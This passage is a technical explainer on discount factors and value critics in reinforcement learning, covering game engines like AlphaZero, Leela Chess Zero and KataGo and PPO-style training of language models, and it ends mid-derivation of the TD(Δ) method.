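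Searching ahead doesn't make a quick win score higher than a slow one. AlphaZero runs many simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play to a leaf of the search tree, where the network estimates the value, v. The program then adds this estimate to a running average, Q, for every move along the line. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* gives the general rule, in which a leaf n steps further down contributes γ^n · v, plus any discounted rewards on the way. At γ = 0.997, a leaf ten steps down contributes about 3% less than its estimated value. At γ = 1, it contributes the full estimate, so a move whose leaves are all valued at 1 has an average of 1, however far away the win is.

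When the averages tie, another part of the search decides. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the formula that selects which move to explore next:

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability that the network's policy head gives the move before any search, N is the number of visits to the move so far, N_total is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that if the moves' values are all equal, the visits end up roughly proportional to P. The program then plays the most visited move, which the policy head already preferred. The policy head also trains on the visit counts, so this training doesn't teach it to prefer the faster win.

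In practice, quick and slow wins rarely get exactly the same estimate. A simulation that reaches checkmate returns exactly 1, while the network might give other winning positions 0.99, so a mate within the search's reach has a small advantage. Mistakes in self-play games also favor quicker wins. If each ply has a 0.1% chance of turning a win into a draw, positions 5 plies from the win have an average result of 0.995, and positions 50 plies away have 0.951. A discount of 0.999 would give certain wins the same values, since γ can be read as the chance of surviving each step. This effect shrinks as the players improve and make fewer mistakes. AlphaZero's training games could also end by resignation, which weakens the effect further because the winner gets the full result without having to finish the game.

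### One algorithm with two discounts

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, uses γ = 1 for board games and 0.997 for Atari. Its value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is several observed rewards followed by a bootstrapped estimate.

Chess and Atari games differ in ways that justify discounting rewards only in Atari. A chess game has one reward, at the end, so the undiscounted return cannot exceed 1. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions at a frame skip of 4, and points may arrive throughout. At γ = 0.997, the effective horizon is about 22 seconds of play. The same discount in chess would reduce the value of a certain win 50 plies away to 0.86.

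MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game because the program doesn't check for terminal positions inside its search tree. During training, the network learns to keep predicting the same value there. With no discount, these imaginary extra moves don't change the value estimate.

An analyst comparing MuZero's critics across games needs to know what each critic estimates as well as the scale of its outputs. The chess critic estimates who will win, while the Atari critic estimates how many points the agent will score soon.

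### Loose endgames and a delayed mate

In Go, the player with more points wins, and the size of the lead doesn't matter. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, often gave away points near the end of games it was winning. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato et al., 2019) attributes this to AlphaGo's win-or-lose reward. The paper argues that a chance of winning close to 0 or 1 can no longer separate the best moves from worse ones.

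Their model of the win probability shows how small the differences become:

P(win) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

In this formula, α is the expected lead on the board, x is the player's bonus points under the rules, and β measures how certain the lead is. If β = 1, a total lead of 10 points gives a win probability of 99.995%, and a lead of 8 points gives 99.966%. A move that loses two points therefore lowers the win probability by 0.03 percentage points, a difference that the network's errors can easily obscure. In a close game, losing the same two points could change a lead of 1 into a deficit of 1 and lower the win probability from 73% to 27%.

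Leela Chess Zero similarly would often move its pieces back and forth in won positions without making progress, which its users called shuffling or trolling. *KataGo* (Smith, 2021), a post on the project's discussion forum, treats this as the chess equivalent of "slack play" in Go, although shuffling in chess gives up time, while a loose move in Go usually gives up points.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) documented a clear example in a program that doesn't search. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. The largest model learned from 15.3 billion evaluated moves and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games.

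Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted this score to a win percentage:

win % = 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368208 · centipawns))

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an advantage in pawns. Ruoss and colleagues labelled all such cases 100%. They divided the scale into 128 equal bins for a categorical output. The top bin starts at 99.2%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 13 pawns, and includes every forced mate.

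In a game against a human rated 2145, the smallest of the transformers could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check. It played a different knight check, which forced mate in five. Both moves fell in the top bin. This tie arose because the conversion to percentages discarded the distance to mate that Stockfish had supplied, not because of self-play. The program also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may not follow the same plan on the next turn.

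### How a won game slips away

Ignoring speed would be harmless if the critic were perfect. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A critic that took these rules into account and made no errors would give a value of 0 to any move that turned a win into a draw. The program could play 40 moves without making progress, but it would always make progress in time to win.

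Real critics make errors, and even small chances of a mistake add up over a longer game. Ruoss and colleagues report that, for this reason, their program sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelmingly won positions. The problem was worse because the network's input included the current board and the counter for the 50-move rule but not the earlier positions, so it couldn't detect a repetition. MuZero's input for chess does include the last 100 board positions, so that it can predict draws correctly.

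Ruoss and colleagues added two corrections outside the network. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, the program sets its win percentage to 50%. If the network and Stockfish both score the network's five best moves above 99%, the program plays the one that Stockfish ranks highest. The first correction works only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the program into a repetition.

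It's hard to tell how much the indecision lowered the transformer's rating. The largest model was rated 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that humans resign lost games while programs play on, which gives the transformer more chances to fail. They also suggest that programs exploit its tactical errors more effectively, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

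Endgame tablebases list the correct result and the distance to mate for every position with few pieces, so researchers can use them to check an engine's moves against perfect play. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on all endgames with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result. They compared an early, weak network with a strong one, both with and without search. The table gives their total counts across all nine types of endgame, about 20.7 million positions.

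| Method | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy head alone | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 47,586 (0.23%) |
| Search with 400 simulations | 171,949 (0.83%) | 714 (0.003%) |

A mistake here is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that keeps the win counts as correct even if it makes the win much slower. With king and queen against a lone king, the strong network made no mistakes, but an engine that moved its queen back and forth between safe squares forever could get the same score. Each test covered a single decision, so the network never had to finish a game.

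The tablebases contain the distance to mate, so the same method could measure how many plies each move wastes. Haque and colleagues leave this to future work, along with how often the engine would run into the 50-move rule. Their results show that the engine rarely throws away a win in one move, but not how reliably it finishes a won game.

### What a discount would cost

A discount factor below 1 would make the engine rate a faster win above an equally certain slower one. It would also make the engine sometimes choose a faster win over a more certain one.

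Suppose γ is 0.99 per ply. A certain win in 50 plies is worth 0.99^50 = 0.605. A gamble with a 64% chance of winning in 5 plies, and a draw otherwise, is worth 0.64 × 0.99^5 = 0.609. The engine would choose the gamble and draw 36% of games that it could have won. This is a serious error, because a tournament awards the same point for a fast win as for a slow one.

The two options have equal value to the engine when the chance of the fast win is γ^45, because the slow win comes 45 plies later. If failure means an immediate loss instead of a draw, the required chance rises to (1 + γ^45)/2.

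| γ per ply | Value of a certain win in 50 plies | Equally good chance of a win in 5 plies, if failing draws | Equally good chance, if failing loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| 0.997 | 0.861 | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

With discounting, the engine's output would also mix the probability of a win with the delay before it, as any discounted critic's output does. Early in a game, all values would shrink towards the value of a draw. At γ = 0.99, a certain win 120 plies away would be worth only 0.30.

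Discounting would help an engine in lost positions. Without a discount, all moves in a lost position tie at −1, so the engine has no basis for choosing the one that delays the loss longest. At γ = 0.99, losing in 50 plies is worth −0.605 and losing in 5 plies is worth −0.951, so the engine would prolong the game as long as it could, giving its opponent more chances to make a mistake.

A discount very close to 1 hardly distorts the choice between speed and safety, but it also barely separates fast wins from slow ones. At 0.9999, certain wins in 5 and 50 plies differ in value by only 0.0045. The value head's errors can be far larger. In one endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, the network valued a move that only draws at 0.914 and a winning move at 0.850, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the error. When errors are this large, a difference of 0.0045 would often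 have no effect on the choice.

### Counting the moves separately

Engine developers have mostly kept the expected result undiscounted and handled speed in a separate quantity.

Classical chess engines commonly account for the speed of a win by scoring a forced mate as a very large constant minus the number of plies it takes. With a constant of 32,000, mate in 5 plies scores 31,995 and mate in 9 plies scores 31,991, while ordinary evaluations stay far below both. The engine therefore ranks any proven mate above any position without one, and a shorter mate above a longer one. It never gives up winning chances for speed, because speed matters only between wins that are already certain. The rule has no effect in a position that is clearly winning but too far from mate for the search to prove it.

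Leela Chess Zero's developers added a learned estimate that also covers such positions. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced the moves-left head, a third output that predicts the remaining length of the game. Its training labels require no extra work, because every finished game shows how many plies remained at each position. The announcement lists possible uses, such as choosing shorter routes to a win, managing the clock, and generating training games with less shuffling. Because the head learns from the engine's own games, long stretches of shuffling in those games lengthen its estimates.

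The search uses the predicted game length to add a bonus for moves that shorten a won game. Karlson Pfannschmidt described values for trying this out in a forum thread, *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* (2020). Game length counts only once the evaluation passes a threshold of 0.3. The bonus is then 0.009 for each ply the move is predicted to save, up to a cap of 0.9. A move that shortens the game by 20 plies would get 0.18, before a further factor that depends on how clearly the engine is winning.

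Unlike a discount, this bonus doesn't change the value head's output, so W, D and L are still the probabilities of a win, draw and loss. But it can influence decisions in the same way a discount does. On a scale from −1 to 1, a bonus of 0.18 is worth as much as 18 percentage points of winning chances when the alternative is a draw. An engine meant to play cautiously would need a higher threshold or a much smaller bonus.

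Pfannschmidt expected the settings to produce the quickest win whenever possible and much less shuffling. The evidence that they did is informal. Brian Richardson wrote in another forum thread, *Lc0 Game Length* (2021), that the head doesn't seem to make the engine stronger but does tend to reduce trolling. Another participant in the discussion Smith started said the project lacked the measurements and experiments to tell whether the head had helped. Both comments could be right, since an engine that already wins from nearly all winning positions would gain little strength by winning faster.

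The head is still in use. Leela Chess Zero's documentation lists it as the only output besides the policy and the win, draw and loss chances.

### Rewarding the margin in Go

Go programs need a different remedy because their loose moves waste points, not necessarily time. Morandin and colleagues note that using the score as the reward could make training unstable, since a single point can change the winner.

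Their program, SAI, plays on a 9×9 board and replaces the single win estimate with the two numbers α and β from the formula above. It can then calculate its chance of winning for any number of bonus points. To train both numbers, the program sometimes restarts a game from the middle and adjusts the bonus to make the position even.

When SAI is far ahead, it can judge moves as if its lead were smaller. Two settings, λ and μ, control this. If its chance of winning is 98%, then with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0 it averages the win probability over a range of bonus points, from the actual number down to the number that would give it a 74% chance, halfway between 98% and 50%. With λ = 1, the range extends to an even game. Raising μ removes the part of the range closest to the actual number. A two-point difference in the score has a visible effect on this average again.

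In the 2020 conference version of the paper, Morandin and colleagues measured how much this hurts a network's results. Three strong networks used the settings only when they estimated their chance of winning above 50%. The table shows their average results as White against copies of themselves with ordinary settings and against a much weaker network. The margins include only games they won.

| λ and μ | Wins against itself | Margin (points) | Wins against weaker network | Margin (points) |
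| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 and 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Even the mildest setting lowered the win rate against an equal opponent by 5 percentage points, while almost doubling the margin. Against the weaker network, it more than doubled the margin without measurably lowering the win rate. How much playing for points reduces wins therefore depends on how well the opponent exploits the extra risk.

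Morandin and colleagues also asked two strong amateurs to look for suboptimal moves by the winner in 40 games, without telling them which program had played. Half of the games were wins by SAI with λ = 1 and μ = 0, and half were wins by Leela Zero, a Go program with an ordinary win estimate, all against the same weaker network. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's 20. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. Leela Zero was still the stronger player, winning 359 of 400 games against SAI.

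KataGo, the Go program that Wu introduced, adds the score directly to the quantity that its search maximizes. If x is the final margin in points, the utility of a game is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is the usual result, +1 or −1. In the second term, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of each search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards.

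Resetting x₀ before every search keeps the curve steepest around the currently expected score, so a few points matter even when the program is far ahead. On a 19×19 board with c = 0.4, finishing 5 points above the expected score adds 0.066 to the utility. Finishing 50 points above it adds 0.308, less than five times as much, so the search gives less weight to huge but unlikely gains. Since a win and a loss differ by 2, the 5 points are worth about 3.3 percentage points of winning chances. KataGo therefore also gives up some safety, in its case for points, but the size of the trade is explicit, and the network still outputs the chance of winning separately.

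Wu didn't measure how much this utility improves endgame play. The available comparison is between training the network with and without extra targets, which are the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Without them, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength. These targets show the network which part of the board it misjudged, which a win or loss alone doesn't.

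KataGo also has a tiny bias towards ending the game slightly sooner. It favours passing when playing on would lead to the same score.

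## Discounting in the value estimates of language models

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually give the model a single reward at the end and set γ to 1, much as AlphaZero's developers did for chess.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each new token is an action. When the model finishes, a program called a verifier checks the answer and gives a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

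### One value for every token

The critic is typically a copy of the language model with a value head, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison explain in *Le Critique* (2026). A single pass over a finished answer gives the value at every token position, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

With γ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, the value at a token is the probability that the answer will be correct, given the text so far. A value of 0.7 means that about 70% of the current policy's continuations from that token would be correct, whether the answer is 10 tokens away or 10,000.

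With other reward scales, the value must be converted to get the chance of success. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The value under this scheme is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success, so a 70% chance gives a value of 0.4. Some engineers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts from a reference model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the critic's prediction can include these penalties. Penalties averaging 0.0001 per token over 2,000 remaining tokens would lower the value by 0.2.

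Changes in the value can show where an answer went right or wrong. In one example from *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), the value rises after the model changes its answer from 1 to 1/2. In another, it drops when the model commits to a wrong formula, before the final answer appears. However, *TPPO* (2026) finds that critics trained with PPO struggle to track how the value changes during reasoning.

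### What a discount per token would do

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so even a discount very close to 1 can have a large effect.

| γ per token | Effective horizon (tokens) | Weight of a reward 500 tokens away | Weight of a reward 5,000 tokens away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
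| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.999, a correct answer 5,000 tokens away is worth about 0.007, even if the model is certain to reach it. A guess ten tokens away with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.0099, so training would favour the guess. The value of the distant answer would also double every 693 tokens as the model approached it, even though the chance of success stayed the same, and an analyst could mistake this rise for progress.

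*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a γ below 1 shortened answers and limited the model's final performance.

### Why λ is not a discount

Like γ, the λ in generalized advantage estimation reduces the influence of later steps, but it doesn't change the value the critic should predict. In language-model training, λ is often 0.95 for both the advantages and the critic's training targets.

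Suppose a critic outputs 0.3 at every token of an answer that turns out to be correct. The table shows the training target for a token 100 steps before the reward.

| γ | λ | Target in this update | Correct value if success is certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.304 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

In the second row, the correct value is still 1, but hardly any of the reward reaches this token directly, so the critic has to pass the reward back through its estimates for later tokens over many updates. In the third row, the critic learns a value close to 0 because that is the correct discounted value.

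### Training critics on long answers

Yuan and colleagues studied why PPO failed on long reasoning problems. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model at γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. Its answers soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Yuan and colleagues traced the failure to two problems with the critic.

The first problem was that the researchers had initialized the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers and gave unfinished ones low scores. The scores therefore rose as the text grew, and each rise produced a positive TD error. These errors added up most for the earliest tokens, and the researchers argue that this pushed the model towards short answers. The second problem was setting λ to 0.95, which gives the final reward a weight of only 0.006 for a token 100 tokens earlier. The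 critic therefore learned the values of early tokens almost entirely from its own faulty estimates.

Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the actor's advantages, to reduce noise. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made the actor's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

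λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

This gives 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens and 0.996 for one of 5,000. The table shows AIME accuracy in percent. The two columns come from different training setups, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | VC-PPO | VAPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Best method without a critic | 35.8 | 50 |
| Full method, without pretraining the critic | not in the ablation table | 11 |
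| Full method, without separate λ for critic and actor | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method, without length-dependent λ | not part of the method | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

The VC-PPO column is weaker evidence against a low λ for the critic than it looks. The score of 29.4 is identical to that of a run with λ = 1 for both critic and actor, and two of the runs' three other scores also match. If the two runs had the same settings, the comparison shows that the actor benefits from a lower λ but doesn't test a low λ for the critic. The VAPO column is more direct evidence, since Yue and colleagues attribute the fall from 60 to 33 to the decay of the reward signal. Pretraining the critic had an even larger effect.

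Researchers disagree about the best λ for the actor. With VC-PPO, accuracy was 41.9% at λ = 0.99 and 29.4% at λ = 1. But in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu and colleagues found training more stable at λ = 1 than at 0.95. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses λ = 0, so the advantage of every token except the last depends entirely on the critic.

λ can also affect the length of answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that with λ below 1, PPO favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. A model that learns to answer briefly may therefore have trained without any discount.

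### Discounting to get shorter answers

At γ = 1, a correct answer earns a language model the same reward however long it is, so training doesn't discourage long answers, which take more computing time. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They don't discount the final answer's tokens or a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model occasionally left out formatting tags that the verifier needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

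For γ close enough to 1, the expected reward is approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the chance of success and L is the average length of successful answers. Accuracy dominates, and the discount mainly decides between equally accurate policies. As with Blackwell optimality, the difficulty is knowing how close to 1 is close enough. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems with 1,000 tokens each, and another solves 88% with 500. Training favours the less accurate policy if γ is below about 0.99996.

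Ayoub and colleagues recommend lowering γ until training accuracy begins to fall. They chose the setting with the shortest answers among those that at least matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy. The table shows some of their test results.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
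| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 21% to 37% shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. But even the undiscounted answers averaged under 1,300 tokens, so it's unclear how well the method would work for models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. *Learning When to Think* (2026) extends the method by giving each of several reasoning modes its own discount.

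Engineers can also discount different rewards differently. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used PPO with one discount factor for correctness and another for a penalty on repeated text. A low discount factor worked well for the penalty because it tied the penalty to the tokens that caused it. For correctness, a low factor made the model give up quickly on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer, and performance fell. The critic in such a run predicts a sum of returns with different discount factors, so no single γ can convert its output into a chance of success.

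### Discounts that count turns

Some models write over several turns and receive feedback after each one. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write and revise CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. Each turn's reward is its own score plus the scores of later turns, discounted by γ per turn.

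With γ = 0.4 and scores of 0, 1.3 and 2.3, the first turn gets 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.89, so the failed first draft receives credit for the kernels that followed. Baronio and colleagues compared discounts of 0.4 and 0.8, and also tried the highest discounted score instead of the sum. The sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although it did worse on the first turn.

A discount of 0.4 per turn is less short-sighted than it looks, because each turn could initially contain up to about 16,000 tokens. For a turn of 10,000 tokens, it is equivalent to a discount of about 0.99991 per token. A discount of 0.999 per token would leave only 0.00005 of a reward's value over the same turn.

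Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, reached the opposite conclusion about discounting turns. Their agents complete tasks in phone-style apps, such as changing an alarm, and a program checks after each turn how much of the task is done. The reward r_t for a turn is proportional to the change in progress, and success brings a further reward at the end. If G_t is the return from turn t onwards, then

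G_t − G_{t+1} = r_t − (1 − γ)G_{t+1}

With γ = 1, a turn that only looks up information gets the same credit as the next turn. With γ = 0.95, it gets 5% less if the later return is positive, so in a 20-turn task with a reward only at the end, the first turn gets 38% of the last turn's credit.

Ma and colleagues found that discounting shortened attempts but also led to failures on hard tasks, and that γ = 1 worked better for all three model sizes. Their result probably differs from that of *Kevin* because the tasks differ. Every turn in *Kevin* produces a complete kernel with its own score, while early turns in an app may only gather information that is useful later. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which also discounts by turn, calls the choice of γ crucial to successful training.

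A critic's time steps can also be turns. *Turn-PPO* (2025) takes the critic's value estimate once per turn, at the last token of the user's message or the environment's response. *VAGEN* (2025) and *VETTA* (2026) use separate discounts for turns and tokens, and *VETTA* leaves the environment's responses out of its token count.

Anyone interpreting such a critic's estimates therefore needs to know the unit of time as well as γ. Suppose an agent is 20 turns from its only reward, and in each turn it writes 500 tokens, makes three tool calls and reads 1,500 tokens of results.

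| What γ counts | Steps left | Weight on the final reward at γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | 20 | 0.98 |
| Tool calls | 60 | 0.94 |
| Tokens the model writes | 10,000 | 0.000045 |
| All tokens | 40,000 | practically 0 |

An output of 0.00004 would mean almost certain failure if γ applies once per turn, but about an 89% chance of success if it applies once per token the model writes.

### Models trained without a critic

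Ayoub et al. and Baronio et al. both used GRPO, a common method without a critic. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If five of eight answers are correct and γ is 1, the average reward of 0.625 estimates the value before the first token. GRPO has no separate estimates for later tokens, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that using such an average for every state approximates the true values poorly.

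Some researchers are returning to critics to get this finer detail. Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics information that the policy couldn't see, such as the correct answer or other attempts at the same problem. This improved training in all four experiments, most of all in Sudoku. To reproduce such a critic's outputs, an analyst needs the extra information as well as the model's text.

Even if a model was trained without a critic, an analyst can estimate the value at a token by sampling many continuations and averaging their rewards. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) uses this approach to compare a token with its alternatives. With 64 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. The estimate measures how often the model succeeds from that token, but it doesn't show whether the network represents that success rate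 internally.

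## Training critics at several discounts at once

An agent can train critics at several discounts with little more computation than it needs for one. The critics usually share a network, with a separate output for each discount. Each output has its own TD error, computed with its own γ, but they all learn from the same experience. If the last shared layer has 512 units, each extra discount adds only 513 parameters. Comparing the outputs for one state gives some information about when the agent expects its rewards.

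### From Horde to γ-nets

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) trained many value estimates in parallel on a mobile robot. Each estimate belongs to a small learner, called a demon, with its own policy, reward signal and a discount that may depend on the state. One demon predicted how long the robot could drive forward before it reached an obstacle. Its reward was 1 per step, and its discount was 1 until a proximity sensor passed a threshold, then 0. Its value was therefore the number of steps left, at about 30 milliseconds per step.

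In another test, eight demons learned from the same 100,000 steps of random spinning, each to maximize a different sensor reading. A single demon that controlled the robot during training needed about 25,000 steps, so training all eight one after another would have taken about twice as many steps. Laptops could run thousands of demons in real time. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) point out in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that an earlier robot study with thousands of predictions had learned about only one policy at a time.

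In Horde, a prediction at a new discount needs a new demon. *Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the critic the discount as an input, as Xu and colleagues did, but trains it on many discounts at every step. In the Atari tests, each step used eight discounts, two at the ends of the range (horizons of 1 and 100 steps) and six chosen at random in between. The network received both γ and the horizon, 1/(1−γ), which separates high discounts more clearly. The training code also multiplied each TD error by 1−γ to keep the large values at long horizons from dominating.

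A γ-net can estimate values for discounts it never trained on, with a small loss of accuracy. When Sherstan and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that a person steered around a wire maze, it had a smaller total error than single-discount predictors at three of four discounts. On Atari, separate networks for fixed discounts were slightly more accurate. Interpolating between two of those networks was also more accurate than the γ-net at intermediate horizons, so the γ-net's main advantage is its compactness. It is reliable only within the range it trained on, so one trained on horizons up to 100 steps can't reliably estimate values at γ = 0.999.

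### Competition for the shared layers

Outputs that share a network can also influence its features unequally. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) calculate in *Short-to-Long* that, in a simplified model with steady rewards, an output at γ = 0.99 contributes 11.6 times as much to the update of the shared features as one at γ = 0.9. The short-horizon outputs may therefore have to use features that mostly suit the long horizon.

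An alternative to sharing one network is to train a separate network for each horizon, here 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its features to the one with the next longer horizon, but errors at the longer horizon don't change the shorter-horizon network. Only the 100-step network, at γ = 0.99, determines the agent's actions. Across 57 Atari games, this agent averaged 1.065 on a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 1. A shared network with four outputs and about the same number of weights averaged 1.029, and a similarly large network with only the 0.99 output averaged about 0.94. Learning several discounts therefore seems to help even in a shared network, and separating the networks seems to add a smaller gain.

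A different problem arises if the actor learns how to weight the outputs for different discounts. *Representation over Routing* (2026) shows that in PPO, the gradient pushes these weights towards whichever discount currently gives the larger advantage. Advantages at different discounts have different scales, so a discount can gain weight because of scale alone.

### What the difference between two critics measures

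Suppose two accurate critics evaluate the same policy at discounts γ₁ and γ₂, with γ₂ the higher. Each value is a sum of the same expected rewards with different weights, so subtracting one from the other gives

V₂(s) − V₁(s) = Σ (γ₂^k − γ₁^k) E[r_k], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Subtracting the value estimate at one discount from the estimate at another cancels the immediate reward, whose weight is 1 at every discount. It also nearly cancels very late rewards, whose weights are close to zero at both discounts. Sherstan and colleagues plot such a difference as an example of a weighting that no single discount can produce.

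For discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, the weight peaks at a delay of about 25 steps, where it is 0.778 − 0.072 = 0.71. For 0.99 and 0.999, it peaks at about 255 steps.

| Delay (steps) | Weight at 0.9 | Weight in 0.99 minus 0.9 | Weight in 0.999 minus 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 255 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
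| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The difference between value estimates at discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 mainly reflects rewards at a middle distance, but the range is wide. A reward's weight in this difference is at least half the maximum for every delay from 5 to 103 steps. If every step gives the same reward, 39% of the difference comes from rewards more than 103 steps away.

### One state read at three discounts

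Take a state that leads to both rewards of the earlier example, X's reward of 1 after 5 steps and Y's reward of 10 after 200 steps. Accurate critics give it these values:

| γ | From the reward of 1 | From the reward of 10 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 8.19 | 9.18 |

If no expected reward is negative, the last column alone gives some information about when rewards arrive. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the contribution of a reward k steps away by 1.1^k. The value rises 3.88-fold, which is between 1.1^14 and 1.1^15, so at least one reward must be within 14 steps and at least one must be 15 or more steps away. The same calculation for 0.99 and 0.999 shows that some reward is at least 154 steps away. The values therefore rule out a single reward at a fixed delay.

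A rise alone would show much less, because positive rewards that come after the next step always make the value rise with γ.

The exact delays and sizes of the rewards remain ambiguous. Rewards of 1 after 5 steps, 3.28 after 100 and 7.79 after 400 would together give the same three values to two decimal places. The critics also can't distinguish a certain reward of 10 from an even chance of 20 or nothing. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) addresses part of this ambiguity by learning a distribution of returns at each discount. But the distributions at two discounts don't determine the distribution of the difference between the returns, because they don't specify how the returns vary together.

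Small errors can also hide the difference. If the environment paid an extra reward of 1 on every step, the values at 0.99 and 0.999 would be about 102 and 1,009. A 1% error in the second value would be larger than the contribution from Y's reward. If rewards can be negative, a late penalty can offset a late reward, so the limits on the delays no longer hold.

### Learning the differences directly

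Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, train a critic whose outputs are the differences themselves. Their method, TD(Δ), uses a rising series of discounts γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on. The first component, W₀, is the ordinary value at γ₀, and each later one is

W_z = V_z − V_{z−1}

where V_z is the value at γ_z. Adding up the components gives the value at the highest discount. To find the update rule, write the Bellman equation for both values and subtract. The reward r cancels, leaving

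W_z(s) = E[γ_z V_z(s′) − γ_{z−1} V_{z−1}(s′)]

Replacing V_z(s′) with V_{z−1}(s′) + W_z(s′) gives

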